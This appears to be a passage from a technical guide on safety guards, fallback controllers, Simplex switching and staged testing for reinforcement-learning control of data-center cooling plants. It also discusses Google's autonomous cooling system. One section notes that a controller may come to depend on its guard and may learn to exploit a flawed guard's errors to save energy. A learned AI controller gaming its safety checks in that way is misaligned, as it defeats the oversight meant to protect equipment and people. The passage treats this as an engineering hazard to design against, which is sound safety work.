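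A timer adds only one input to a neural network, but a shield that lists every state has to list each one once for every possible timer value. A 30-minute wait with decisions every five minutes has six possible timer values, so the example room's 2,100 states would become 12,600.

Wang and colleagues, whose simulated data center appeared in the comparison of look-ahead models, used a state of five measurements. The state left out the last command and a timer because their guard had no memory and didn't need them.

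### When every unsafe request earns the same reward

Projection can also stop a controller from learning. Suppose the best setpoint in the example room is 23 °C, because warmer air makes the servers' fans speed up and use more extra power than the chiller saves. Let the penalty for each step be (setpoint − 23)², and let the guard lower every request above 24 °C to 24 °C.

| Request | Setpoint sent | Cost without the guard | Cost with the guard |
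|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | 23.5 °C | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 24.0 °C | 24.0 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24.5 °C | 24.0 °C | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 25.0 °C | 24.0 °C | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Training typically changes the policy a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the cost. Without the guard, a policy that requests 25 °C would gradually move down to 23 °C, because each small reduction lowers the cost. With the guard, requests of 24.9 °C and 25 °C both leave the plant at 24 °C, so they have the same cost. The gradient is zero, so the policy keeps requesting 25 °C and the plant stays a degree warmer than is best. Random exploration helps only if it is large enough to take some requests below 24 °C.

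Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, because projection turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one. When the controller sets several commands at once, the reward is flat only in the direction that leads back to the safe region, so the policy can still improve by moving along the region's edge. In one of their drone examples, the policy settled on an unsafe command, and projection turned it into a safe command that was not the best one available.

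Other guards create similar flat regions. If a replacement guard sends 22.5 °C in place of every unsafe request, all unsafe requests earn the same reward. With the setpoint at 22 °C, a rate limit of 0.5 °C changes any request above 22.5 °C to 22.5 °C, so those requests also earn the same reward.

How much this matters depends on where the training program applies the guard. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward from each command. If the program treats the guard as part of the plant, the critic has to learn from data that the reward is flat in this region. A perfect critic would have no slope there to direct the policy, but errors in the critic's estimates may leave some.

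The alternative is to build the projection into the policy as its last layer and calculate gradients through it. In the example, the layer computes

sent setpoint = min(24, request).

Its derivative is 1 below 24 °C and exactly 0 above, so no error in the critic can help. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one definite command for each state, this version did much worse on three of the four tasks (higher returns, meaning those closer to zero, are better):

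| Task | Guard as part of the plant | Guard inside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 |
| Obstacle course | −34.2 | −51.3 |
| Heat pump and battery | −16.1 | −26.5 |

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions learn identically when the algorithm samples commands from a learned distribution and estimates only the value of states.

### Penalizing interventions

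The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the guard intervenes, for example

penalty = w × (request − sent command)²,

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. With w = 1 in the example room, a request for 25 °C costs 1 + 1 = 2 and a request for 24.5 °C costs 1.25, so the policy again has a reason to move down. Near 24 °C, exploration takes some requests below the limit, where the ordinary cost leads on to 23 °C.

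This penalty has an easier job than the penalty for overheating discussed at the start, because the guard still blocks the unsafe command.

The results for the heat pump and battery show what the penalty can cost. With TD3 and the guard as part of the plant, Markgraf and colleagues measured:

| Penalty weight | Interventions per test run | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −16.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | −18.7 |
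| 0.5 | 0.4 | −20.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −23.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | −20.9 |

Even the smallest penalty weight prevented most interventions, but every weight lowered the return. The returns had standard deviations of 8 to 12, so the ranking of the weights means little. With A2C, an algorithm that samples commands from a learned distribution, however, a weight of 2 cut interventions from 17.5 to 2.2 and slightly improved the return, from −14.1 to −13.4.

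On the obstacle course, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, a weight of 2 with TD3 backfired, raising the average number of interventions from 84 to 97 and lowering the return from −34.2 to −48.1. A cooling plant that saves the most energy at its temperature limit may behave similarly, so it makes sense to start with a small weight and check energy use as well as interventions.

When the guard is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing gradient because the projection still blocks it, so the correction has to reach the policy another way. One method adds the squared distance between the request and the sent command directly to the policy's training objective. This brings requests back only to the edge of the safe range and doesn't account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate critic to predict all future penalties,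 which can also move the policy into the interior of the safe range. With this critic, the return on the heat pump task rose from −26.5 to between −12.6 and −14.6, depending on the weight. These returns were better than any of the TD3 results with the guard as part of the plant, but the guard still intervened 11 to 15 times per run.

Calculating gradients through the projection is slow. Training took about 4 times as long on the obstacle course and 12 times as long on the heat pump task. On a real plant where the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the computer would have enough time for this, but in a simulator, a 12-fold slowdown would turn an eight-hour training run into a four-day one. It is simpler to start with the guard as part of the plant and a small penalty, and to move the guard inside the policy only if the requests stay stuck.

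### Copying the old controller first

Wang and colleagues reduced unsafe requests by training their policy to copy a conventional controller before reinforcement learning, which gave it a safer starting point. In this first stage, they minimized the average squared difference between the policy's commands and the recorded ones. During reinforcement learning, a guard corrected the policy's commands. They ran all the experiments in EnergyPlus, a building energy simulator.

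Copying the old controller was not enough by itself to prevent violations. Without the guard, the policy caused none in the first three days. Violations began on the fourth day, as training for savings moved the policy away from the old controller's behavior, and continued until about the twentieth. The total number of violations was still lower than for a policy that had started from scratch.

The table adds two simpler kinds of protection to the earlier comparison of look-ahead models, along with the size of the violations, for 50 days of learning in a data center cooled by chilled water. Except for the last row, the counts are approximate, worked out from percentages in the paper:

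| Protection during learning | Violations | Three quarters of violations were below |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for high temperatures only | 500 | 14.5 °C over |
| Maximum cooling after an unsafe reading | 360 | 7.6 °C over |
| Correction with a linear model | 500 | 2.3 °C over |
| Correction with a model that assumes the room settles | 450 | 1.5 °C over |
| Correction with a model of the gradual response | 5 | 0.8 °C over |

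The linear guard allowed about as many violations as the penalty alone, but they were much smaller. In a second data center, where refrigerant cooled the air directly, it allowed slightly more. Training with a guard therefore doesn't make up for a poor prediction model.

The best guard added little to energy use. With a recorded server load, a controller with only the temperature penalty drew 79.5 kW and broke the limit 3,446 times. The most cautious look-ahead guard cut violations to 18 and raised the draw to 82.2 kW. EnergyPlus's built-in controller drew 110.7 kW, so the guard reduced the possible saving by about 9%.

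Across the experiments, the guarded controllers used 22.7 to 26.6% less power than the built-in controller. These savings are probably optimistic for a real plant. The built-in controller holds the temperature at a setpoint and isn't designed to save energy, whereas the 9 and 13% savings in the 2022 building trials were relative to a tuned controller. In the earlier runs with only a temperature penalty, the servers themselves drew over 20% less power, because cooler supply air let their fans slow down. That saving depends on how accurately the simulator models the fans.

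The same group extended the method to rooms with uneven temperatures. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified airflow model to predict temperatures at many points and reports 14% less power use than PID control. The guard's training data came from a detailed airflow simulation, so collecting it did not require overheating a real room.

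Some violations remained because the server load is partly random. Wang and colleagues suggest handling these by checking the temperature every second and having a standby cooling unit blow cold air into the hot zone when its temperature nears the limit.

### A controller that depends on its guard

A controller can do well in training and still request unsafe commands constantly. The reward depends on what the plant did, so without a penalty for interventions, a request for 25 °C that the guard cuts to 24 °C earns the same reward as a request for 24 °C. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the guard is treated as part of the plant or part of the policy, so a controller can be optimal without making safe requests itself. In their drone task, a controller trained without the penalty triggered the guard an average of 194 times per test run, and the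 runs were apparently 200 steps long.

This becomes a problem when someone changes the guard. Suppose the controller in the example room has learned to request 25 °C, and an engineer raises the limit from 24 to 25 °C to save a little energy. The setpoint goes straight to 25 °C, and the next load jump overheats the room. During training, 25 °C was one of many requests with the same result, so the controller's choice of it does not show that it works well.

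Removing a rate limit could be worse. If a controller alternates between requesting 25 and 18 °C, a limit of 0.5 °C per step lets the setpoint move up and down by only half a degree. Without the limit, the setpoint would move by 7 °C every five minutes. Markgraf and colleagues kept the guard in place in all their test runs, so the runs show how much the controllers depended on it, but not what would happen without it.

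Frequent interventions also create more opportunities for guard errors. Suppose the guard approves a bad correction once in every 1,000 interventions. At 288 decisions a day, a controller that triggers the guard on 97% of them would send a bad command to the plant about every four days. At 1%, this would happen about once a year. The estimate assumes that the guard's error rate stays the same, but a controller trained against a flawed guard may learn to exploit its errors, since a breach the guard misses can save energy.

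There is a good case for accepting some dependence on the guards. Conventional controllers depend on the compressor timers below them, and nobody expects them to work safely without those timers. Masking makes dependence unavoidable, because the controller never learns which of the forbidden commands are bad. Training a controller to avoid every intervention can also waste energy, as the heat pump results suggest, without making the plant any safer than if the guard had intervened.

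This argument is strongest for a fixed command limit in the building management system, which is simple enough to verify completely and keeps working if the learned controller's computer fails. The argument is weaker for a look-ahead check, which relies on a fitted model that can become inaccurate as equipment ages. Su and colleagues warn that even methods with theoretical guarantees may fail on real power systems, because the simulation differs from the actual grid. If a look-ahead check intervenes on most decisions, the plant's safety depends on that model all day, so an intervention penalty is worth some lost energy.

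Engineers should treat the controller and its guard as one system. If they change a limit, they need to run the combination in the simulator again, and possibly retrain the controller, before returning it to the plant. Loosening a limit needs the most care, because the controller may have been issuing commands beyond the old limit for months without any data on their effects.

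## Handing control back to a conventional controller

The guards described so far correct or refuse individual commands and rely on the learned controller to send a better one a few minutes later. Sometimes no better command comes, because the data are wrong, a computer has failed or no command satisfies the limits. The plant then needs a fallback controller, and the handover to it must also be safe.

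### When to leave learned control

The building management system should make this decision, because it doesn't depend on the network. It needs a rule for each trigger:

| Trigger | How the site detects it | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A condition limit broken by more than a set amount | Its own sensors | Urgent |
| No permitted command | A message that says so | Urgent if the plant is near a limit |
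| Stale data | Old time stamps on the readings | Urgent if the plant's state is unknown |
| Lost connection | A missing heartbeat, the regular signal that shows the link works | Urgent if the plant is near a limit |
| Operator's choice | A switch at the site | Gentle, unless the operator decides otherwise |

The exit itself takes four steps:

1. Stop accepting the learned controller's commands and delete any that are still waiting.
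2. Record the trigger, the readings and the last command that the plant carried out.
3. Start the fallback controller from that command.
4. Alert an operator, and lock out learned control until someone has found the cause.

Lost connections are routine. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from an American engineers' society, notes that a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. At one command every five minutes, that is 105 missed commands.

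The plant determines how many missed commands the site can tolerate. Suppose the load in the example room jumps just after the last command received, and the fallback later sends 22.5 °C or colder in one step. If the fallback does this as soon as the next command is overdue, the learned controller can safely leave the setpoint at 24 °C. If the fallback waits for one more command, the warmest safe setpoint is 23.4 °C, and if it waits for two more, 23.0 °C. These limits are stricter than the earlier estimate for holding a command because the load jumps before the first command goes missing.

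### Who may switch it back on

An incident with driverless mining trucks shows why a restored connection should not restart learned control. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes trucks that stopped, as designed, when a communications trailer failed. Operators went to recover them by hand while other staff deactivated vehicles in the area, believing that no truck could resume by itself. Deactivating the last vehicle that had lost communications removed the safety zone holding the trucks in place. The trucks resumed their last command while the operators were walking up to board them.

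In Queensland in 2023, an excavator operator left the cab during a similar outage. According to NSPE, the link came back as the operator was returning, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that the state's mines inspectorate told mine managers to review their start-up procedures after communications outages.

A technician may well open up a chiller during an outage. Locking out the machine's power is still the main protection, but the control system can help by letting old commands expire and by requiring the learned controller to request control when the link is restored, rather than take it automatically. The person who switches control should be at the site, or in contact with it, and know who is working on the plant.

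### Google's autonomous cooling system

In August 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that a learned controller was directly running the cooling in several Google data centers. A 2016 version had only made recommendations, which the operators found too much work to carry out by hand (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

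Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. The local control system at the data center then checked the actions again before carrying them out. The announcement lists eight safety mechanisms:

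1. The program estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
2. Two layers checked each action. The cloud program used constraints that the operators had defined, and the local system used its own set.
3. The cloud program and the plant stayed in constant communication.
4. The system continuously monitored whether the learned controller was violating constraints.
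5. If it did, control automatically went to a "neutral state".
6. Transfers were smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
7. Conventional rules stood by as a backup.
8. Operators could override the learned controller at any time.

Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Google reported that cooling efficiency had improved by 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later. Both figures compare energy used per ton of cooling with the same data centers' past performance, and Google didn't say in its announcement whether it had adjusted them for weather or server load. Savings were smaller in the 2022 building trials, which accounted for weather and load, but those trials were in different plants.

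The announcement leaves out the details most useful for designing an exit procedure. It gives no thresholds for a violation, no count of failovers and no temperatures during a handover. It also doesn't define the neutral state, which could be the old rules, a fixed safe setting or the last command. These options can lead to very different temperatures. In the example room after a load jump, holding the setpoint at 24.5 °C leads to 29 °C, while a fixed setpoint of 21 °C leads to 25.5 °C.

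In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who helped build the system, recalls that the learned controller kept the operators' existing limits on temperatures, pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could turn on and off. He also describes standing beside a bus-sized chiller in a 90-megawatt data center when a colleague started it by sending a code change from a laptop. It was a welcome demonstration of control from the cloud, but a remote start like this could endanger someone who didn't know the machine was about to start.

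Gao later co-founded Phaidra, whose *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) lists four triggers that return a plant to local control: sensor drift, a lost connection, wrongly configured constraints and a detected cyberattack. It doesn't give thresholds or failover counts.

### Exit rules in the 2022 trials

The 2022 building trials had simpler published rules. Luo and colleagues report that control returned automatically to the ordinary sequence of operations if the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no command because of a software bug or conflicting limits. Google's team and Trane could also each switch the learned controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The paper is less clear about whether a manual restart was also needed after an automatic exit.

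The exits helped find faults, since the team discovered some data problems only after the building had switched away from the learned controller. If the learned controller resumed automatically and without notice, the team would lose that information, which is another reason to require a person to switch it back on.

The trials don't show how well the handovers went, because the analysis left out the two hours after each one.

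### Smooth transfer

In a smooth (bumpless) transfer, the incoming controller starts from the present command. Otherwise, the command can jump unnecessarily.

Say the learned controller leaves the setpoint in the example room at 24.5 °C, with the room settled at 26.5 °C, and the fallback requests 21 °C. The fallback could be the conventional controller from the discussion of windup, which aims for 26 °C and adds up past errors. While it runs unused in the background, the room stays 0.5 °C above its target, and the sum keeps growing. After eight decisions it requests

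24 − 0.5 − 0.6 × 4 = 21.1 °C,

although 24 °C would be enough to bring the room to 26 °C. The incremental formula, which calculates each request from the last command sent, avoids this. Its first request is 24.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 24.2 °C.

*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports that the command stayed smooth when switching between two incremental controllers, both in steady state and during a transient. Controllers with a more complicated internal state need more preparation. For a wind turbine, *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) sets the incoming controller's internal state so that the past inputs and outputs it implies match the turbine's actual recent ones as closely as possible.

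A fallback that always sends 21 °C has no memory to adjust, so only a ramp can smooth its arrival. The trouble is that the reason for the handover may be an emergency. Suppose the load jumps just after a decision. Five minutes later the room is at 27.48 °C, and the violation triggers the exit. The speed of the ramp now matters a great deal:

| Change per decision | Setpoint reaches 21 °C after | Peak temperature | Time above 27 °C after the handover |
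|---|---|---|---|
| All 3.5 °C at once | 0 minutes | 27.48 °C | 3 minutes |
| 1.5 °C | 10 minutes | 27.49 °C | 9 minutes |
| 0.5 °C | 30 minutes | 27.93 °C | 26 minutes |

With a normal load, even the slowest ramp is safe, and it puts less strain on the equipment. The site can therefore predict the temperature for each ramp and use the slowest one that keeps the temperature within the limit. If none does, it should use the fastest ramp that the equipment tolerates. If it can't make a prediction because the readings are stale, it should assume the worst case.

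A smooth transfer can still be fast. In the same emergency, the incremental controller would lower the setpoint from 24.5 to 22.6 °C in its first decision, because the temperature has risen quickly and is well above target. Smooth transfer removes the jump caused by the controller's outdated memory but keeps the change needed to cool the room.

### Simplex: leaving before the limit

A violation trigger acts only after the plant has broken a limit. The Simplex architecture is designed to switch earlier. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that has been proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them.

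Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the switching rule with a small rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. Its stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

A rover moving at 4 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 4 meters to stop, so the fallback controller can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is more than 4 meters away. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the plant safe from that point on. The decision module switches to the fallback if the learned controller's next command would take the plant out of the recoverable states.

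This test is stricter than membership of the safe set because the fallback's own commands have to work, whereas membership only requires that some sequence of permitted commands works. A gentler transfer has to start earlier. In the example room after a load jump, a fallback that moves the setpoint straight to 21 °C can recover from any reading up to 27 °C. One that lowers the setpoint from 24.5 °C by only 0.5 °C per decision has to take over before the room passes 24.07 °C.

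The fallback controller doesn't need to be as capable as the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. In a cooling plant, the fallback can therefore be inefficient as long as it is dependable.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tried Simplex on power equipment in a real-time simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels on a small local grid, with a conventional voltage controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. To test the switching module, they replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched to the fallback after an average of 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage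 would have broken the limit after 130.2. The margin was about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, so the module gave up little performance by switching early.

In normal runs on the simplest of three grid setups, the trained network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, against 102.3 for the fallback. It never triggered the switch. The result is good but depends on an accurate model. The equations behind the switching rule matched the simulator's average voltage to within about 0.1%, and few people know a building's cooling plant that well.

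### Repeated switching

In the classic Simplex design, the fallback controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. Most owners will want to return to the learned controller to regain its savings, but a careless rule for doing so can make the two controllers alternate.

Suppose the site returns control to the learned controller as soon as the example room is below 27 °C. After the load jump, the fallback's 21 °C setpoint cools the room from 27.48 to 26.70 °C in five minutes. The learned controller then takes over and sets 24.5 °C again, and the room warms to 27.61 °C. The setpoint keeps changing by 3.5 °C every five minutes, and the room exceeds its temperature limit in every cycle.

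A minimum time in fallback stops this rapid alternation. With a minimum of one hour, each cycle takes at least 65 minutes, which gives the plant time to settle. But that still allows 22 exits a day if the learned controller keeps making the same mistake. The site should also limit the number of automatic returns, for example to one a day after a lost connection and none after a violation. Research on switched controllers uses a similar idea, called dwell time. *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024) requires both a minimum average time between switches and smooth transfer, to prevent jumps that could burn out circuit components.

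It is better still to check what the learned controller would do if it returned. Phan and colleagues simulate the controller on a model of the plant for a number of steps and hand back control only if it wouldn't trigger another exit. In the example room, this check would catch the problem at once, because the simulation would show 24.5 °C leading to 29 °C.

The current trend is a weaker guide to when the learned controller can resume, because a trend under the fallback doesn't show what would happen without it. Damare and colleagues' return rule compares the safety margin with its current rate of change, and also checks whether the plant would stay within its operating bounds whatever the command. In the example room, the trend test on its own, with a 30-minute horizon, would pass 15 minutes after the first reading below 27 °C, when the fallback has brought the room to 25.8 °C. If the learned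 controller then resumed, it would break the limit again within five minutes.

Both groups write that the return rule doesn't affect safety, because the exit rule still applies. This is true of their models, but in a chiller plant each return can also mean another compressor start, so repeated switching is itself a hazard.

### Is the fallback safe?

Years of uneventful operation are good evidence that a conventional controller works, but mostly in conditions that it created itself. For example, suppose a fallback lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C per decision. If the load jumps while it is holding 22 °C, the room peaks at 25.43 °C. If it takes over from a learned controller at 24.5 °C, the same jump raises the room to 27.93 °C. In a chiller plant, the fallback might also take over with one chiller running when it would have run two, and be unable to start the second until its restart timer runs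 out. Before the learned controller stops a chiller, the guard should therefore check that the fallback could cope if it had to take over a minute later.

A failed sensor can also mislead both controllers at once. If the room thermometer sticks at 25 °C, the learned controller may leave the room too warm. A conventional controller that aims for 26 °C and uses the same thermometer will raise the setpoint to its maximum of 25 °C. After a load jump, the room then warms toward 29.5 °C while every reading looks normal. The proof by Phan and colleagues excludes this case because it assumes that both controllers know the full state of the plant. A separate sensor for the fallback helps, as does a last resort that needs no thermometer, such as a fixed setpoint of 21 °C, which wastes energy but keeps the room at 25.5 °C or below for any load in the design range.

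Fallback controllers also go out of date. Gao notes in the interview with Sequoia Capital that fixed rules perform differently years after they were tuned, because pipes corrode, heat exchangers foul and owners replace equipment. A fallback controller that has not run for a year may contain rules for a pump that has been removed, and the operators may have forgotten how to supervise the controller. The 2022 trials alternated between the two controllers daily, so both ran regularly, and an owner could do the same less often.

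Phaidra expects plants to need less excess redundancy as control gets more precise. But if a designer cuts spare equipment on that basis, the plant may not have enough cooling capacity when the less precise conventional controller takes over.

Engineers disagree about how much proof a fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that does most of its verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second view and replaces advance proof with checks while the system runs. In its aircraft example, aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. This approach is attractive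 for buildings, where hardly anyone has proved that the old sequence of operations is safe. But the checks need a model of the plant, so engineers must show that the model is sound instead.

### Staying close to a trusted rule

Simplex gives the learned controller complete freedom until the moment it loses control. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, instead limit how far it may depart from a trusted rule at every step. Their method guarantees that after any number of steps h,

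learned controller's total cost ≤ (1 + λ) × trusted rule's total cost + h × b.

The cost is whatever the owner needs to keep low, such as degrees above a comfortable temperature. Saving energy is a separate goal of the controller. λ and b set how much extra cost is acceptable. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, if the trusted rule would have a total cost of 10 after 12 steps, the learned controller's total cost may be at most 1.1 × 10 + 12 × 0.5 = 17. The bound holds in every run, including the first, before the controller has learned anything.

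The difficulty is that the trusted rule isn't running, so nobody can measure its cost. Yang and colleagues get around this by bounding how much a different command could change the cost, now and later. At each step, the program moves the learned controller's command toward the trusted rule's until

Γ × difference between the two commands ≤ D,

where Γ is the most that one unit of difference can add to the total cost, and D is an allowance. The allowance grows at every step and shrinks when the controller uses it.

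Suppose the trusted rule in the example room sends 21 °C, the learned controller requests 24.5 °C, Γ is 2.5 and the allowance grows by 0.5 per step. The first command can differ from the trusted one by at most 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 °C, so the plant receives 21.2 °C. If the controller follows the trusted rule for the first six steps, the allowance reaches 3.5 at the seventh, and that command can be as high as 22.4 °C.

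The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows upper bounds on how strongly the cost and the plant's next state respond to a change in the command or the present state. Overestimates are safe but leave less freedom, and underestimates void the guarantee.
- Under the trusted rule, a small disturbance has a limited effect later, and the designer knows a bound on it.
- The trusted rule itself responds gradually, so that a small change in the readings never causes a sudden change in its command.

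The last assumption fits chiller plants poorly. If the sequence of operations starts a second chiller at 160 tons, a tiny change in load near that point causes a very large change in command. The method therefore suits continuous settings, such as water temperature, better than staging.

The bound also applies to a running total, not to each moment. A controller that stays close to the trusted rule all night builds up slack, so it could allow a short, hot spell in the morning without breaking the bound. Yang and colleagues treat keeping a plant out of forbidden states as a separate problem, so the 27 °C limit would still need its own guard.

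The bound also permanently limits performance. More training brings the controller closer to the best performance possible within the bound, but not to the best possible without it, and the gap can be larger when the trusted rule is far from optimal. Yang and colleagues give data center cooling as a motivating example, but their experiments were on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions. The method never broke its bound in those experiments, and it has not been tested on a cooling plant.

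## Testing the guards, switching on in stages and watching for failure

Every guard relies on assumptions about the plant, such as how fast it warms, which sensors work and what the fallback controller can cope with. Engineers can check many of these assumptions before the learned controller commands anything. They can check the rest by giving it control a little at a time:

| Stage | What runs | What to show before moving on |
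|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded data | Controller and guards process old sensor readings | The model responds correctly to changes in its commands, and the guards seldom block the old controller's routine commands |
| 2. Simulation | Controller and guards run a simulated plant | No broken limits under any plausible plant model, including during faults |
| 3. Hardware tests | The real control computers and network run a simulated or small physical plant | Every test fault gets the right response in time |
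| 4. Running without acting | The controller reads live sensors, but its commands only go into a log | Forecasts match the readings, and engineers can explain every intervention |
| 5. Part of the plant | The learned controller runs some units | Limits hold as well as before, and operators have practiced switching it off |
| 6. Full control, narrow limits | The learned controller runs every unit | The same results in hot weather and at high load |
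| 7. Wider limits | Engineers loosen one limit at a time | Energy use falls, and the plant keeps enough margin for the worst disturbance |

When something fails, the team should go back to the earliest stage that can reproduce the failure. After a breach in a live room, for example, the team should add that case to the simulator.

The site also has to measure savings against its own tuned controller, because published figures are a poor guide. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which reported energy savings ranged from 2 to 89% for machine learning and from 5 to 90% for simple heuristics.

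### Does the model respond to its commands?

In their building trials, Luo and colleagues found that some models predicted recorded data well even though the commands had no effect on their predictions. Average prediction error can't reveal this fault, so the team wrote unit tests, which are small checks that each cover one behavior.

Each test changes one command at a recorded moment, keeps every other input fixed, and compares the change in the model's prediction with the change engineers expect. In one test, the team raised and lowered the chillers' 42 °F setpoint by 0.5 °F to see how the predicted energy use responded. In another, they changed the number of chillers from two to one. The expectations came from cooling experts and historical data, and eventually covered a few dozen relationships.

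For the example room, the expected answers follow from its equation, which can also be written as

new y = 0.393 × u + 0.393 × d + 0.607 × old y.

Suppose the old controller always sent a setpoint of 22 °C. A model could then treat the first term as a constant and still predict every record perfectly:

| Change of 1 °C in | Correct change in the next reading | Change predicted by the faulty model |
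|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 0.39 °C | 0 °C |
| Heat offset | 0.39 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Present room temperature | 0.61 °C | 0.61 °C |

To a controller that uses this model, all setpoints look equally safe, so it would choose the cheapest, 25 °C.

Luo and colleagues combined their tests into one score:

score = average over all relationships of (average error in the predicted change ÷ a typical size for that relationship).

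This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team cut the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions. The team accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

But an average can hide a dangerous fault. If 29 relationships have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 1, the average is only 0.13, even though the model may have missed the effect of water flow entirely. Each relationship behind a condition limit should have its own pass mark. A controller that retrains every day also needs to pass the tests every day.

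### From simulator to test rig

A 2025 benchmark for liquid cooling includes a similar plan for moving from simulation to a real plant. Naug and colleagues, who built it, propose four phases:

1. Train the policy and develop its guards in their Frontier simulator.
2. Test the controller on a small physical liquid-cooling rig.
3. Run it in a real data center in "shadow mode", where it only logs its commands.
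4. Give it limited, supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

The paper covers only the first phase, and the plan for the others sets no pass criteria, such as a number of hours or a maximum number of interventions. The rig is a good idea because it tests the simulator as well as the controller. If the rig warms faster than the simulator predicts, engineers need to recheck every guard they tuned in the simulator.

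The benchmark's own results show why a larger plant needs a new test. Naug and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated system with five server cabinets and two cooling towers, where it kept server temperatures between 20 and 40 °C for 95.6% of the time. They then tried it on larger systems without retraining:

| Cabinets | Cooling towers | Time in range, learned controller | Time in range, conventional controller |
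|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 96.3% | 71.9% |
| 15 | 2 | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 94.1% | 75.3% |
| 25 | 4 | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The learned controller did better than the conventional one every time, but the result for ten cabinets did not indicate that there would be a drop at fifteen. The fifteen-cabinet system has the most cabinets per tower, which may explain the drop.

### Fault tests for the guards

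A guard that has never intervened may be unnecessary or broken. Engineers can find out which by creating the faults it is supposed to handle, first in simulation, then on test hardware. They should repeat a fault on the real plant only with an operator present and spare cooling available.

| Fault | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Keep repeating the last reading while the load changes | The guard flags the sensor by the next decision and assumes the worst case |
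| Lost link | Unplug the network, then separately delay the messages | The fallback controller takes over on time, and reconnecting does not restart learned control |
| Load jump | Switch on load banks, which are large electric heaters | The guard lowers the setpoint enough at the first decision |
| Failed pump | Stop one pump with a standby ready | The standby starts and an alarm sounds, without waiting for the learned controller |
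| Conflicting limits | In simulation, add a rule that forbids the setpoints the room needs | The guard reports that no command is permitted and hands over, instead of quietly holding the last command |

Each test should start from the least favorable state that the limits allow. Suppose a pump failure in the example room makes the supply air jump to 28 °C, whatever the setpoint. With the normal heat offset, the room then heads for 30 °C and reaches its 27 °C limit after

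10 × ln((30 − starting temperature) ÷ (30 − 27)) minutes.

That takes 6.9 minutes from 24 °C but only 2.9 minutes from 26 °C, the room's steady temperature at the warmest permitted setpoint. A standby pump that restores cold air in five minutes would pass a test started at 24 °C but fail one started at 26 °C. The learned controller acts every five minutes, so this protection has to be in a lower layer.

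The frozen sensor test needs a change in load or setpoint because a steady reading is normal in a settled room. If the load jumps while the room is steady at 26 °C, a guard can still prevent a breach if it detects at the first decision that the reading has not risen, but by the second decision it is too late.

Some tests should combine faults, because a single event can cause several. A brief loss of power, for example, can stop a pump, reset the network and make thousands of servers restart at once. Testers should also run the guard on a week of ordinary data without faults to measure how often it raises false alarms, because operators soon start to ignore a guard that raises many.

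If a guard fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails in less than 10% of cases, it has to pass 29 tests in a row. For less than 1%, it has to pass 299. Repeating an identical simulation adds no evidence, so each run needs a different load, starting temperature and fault time. The result applies only to the kinds of fault tested.

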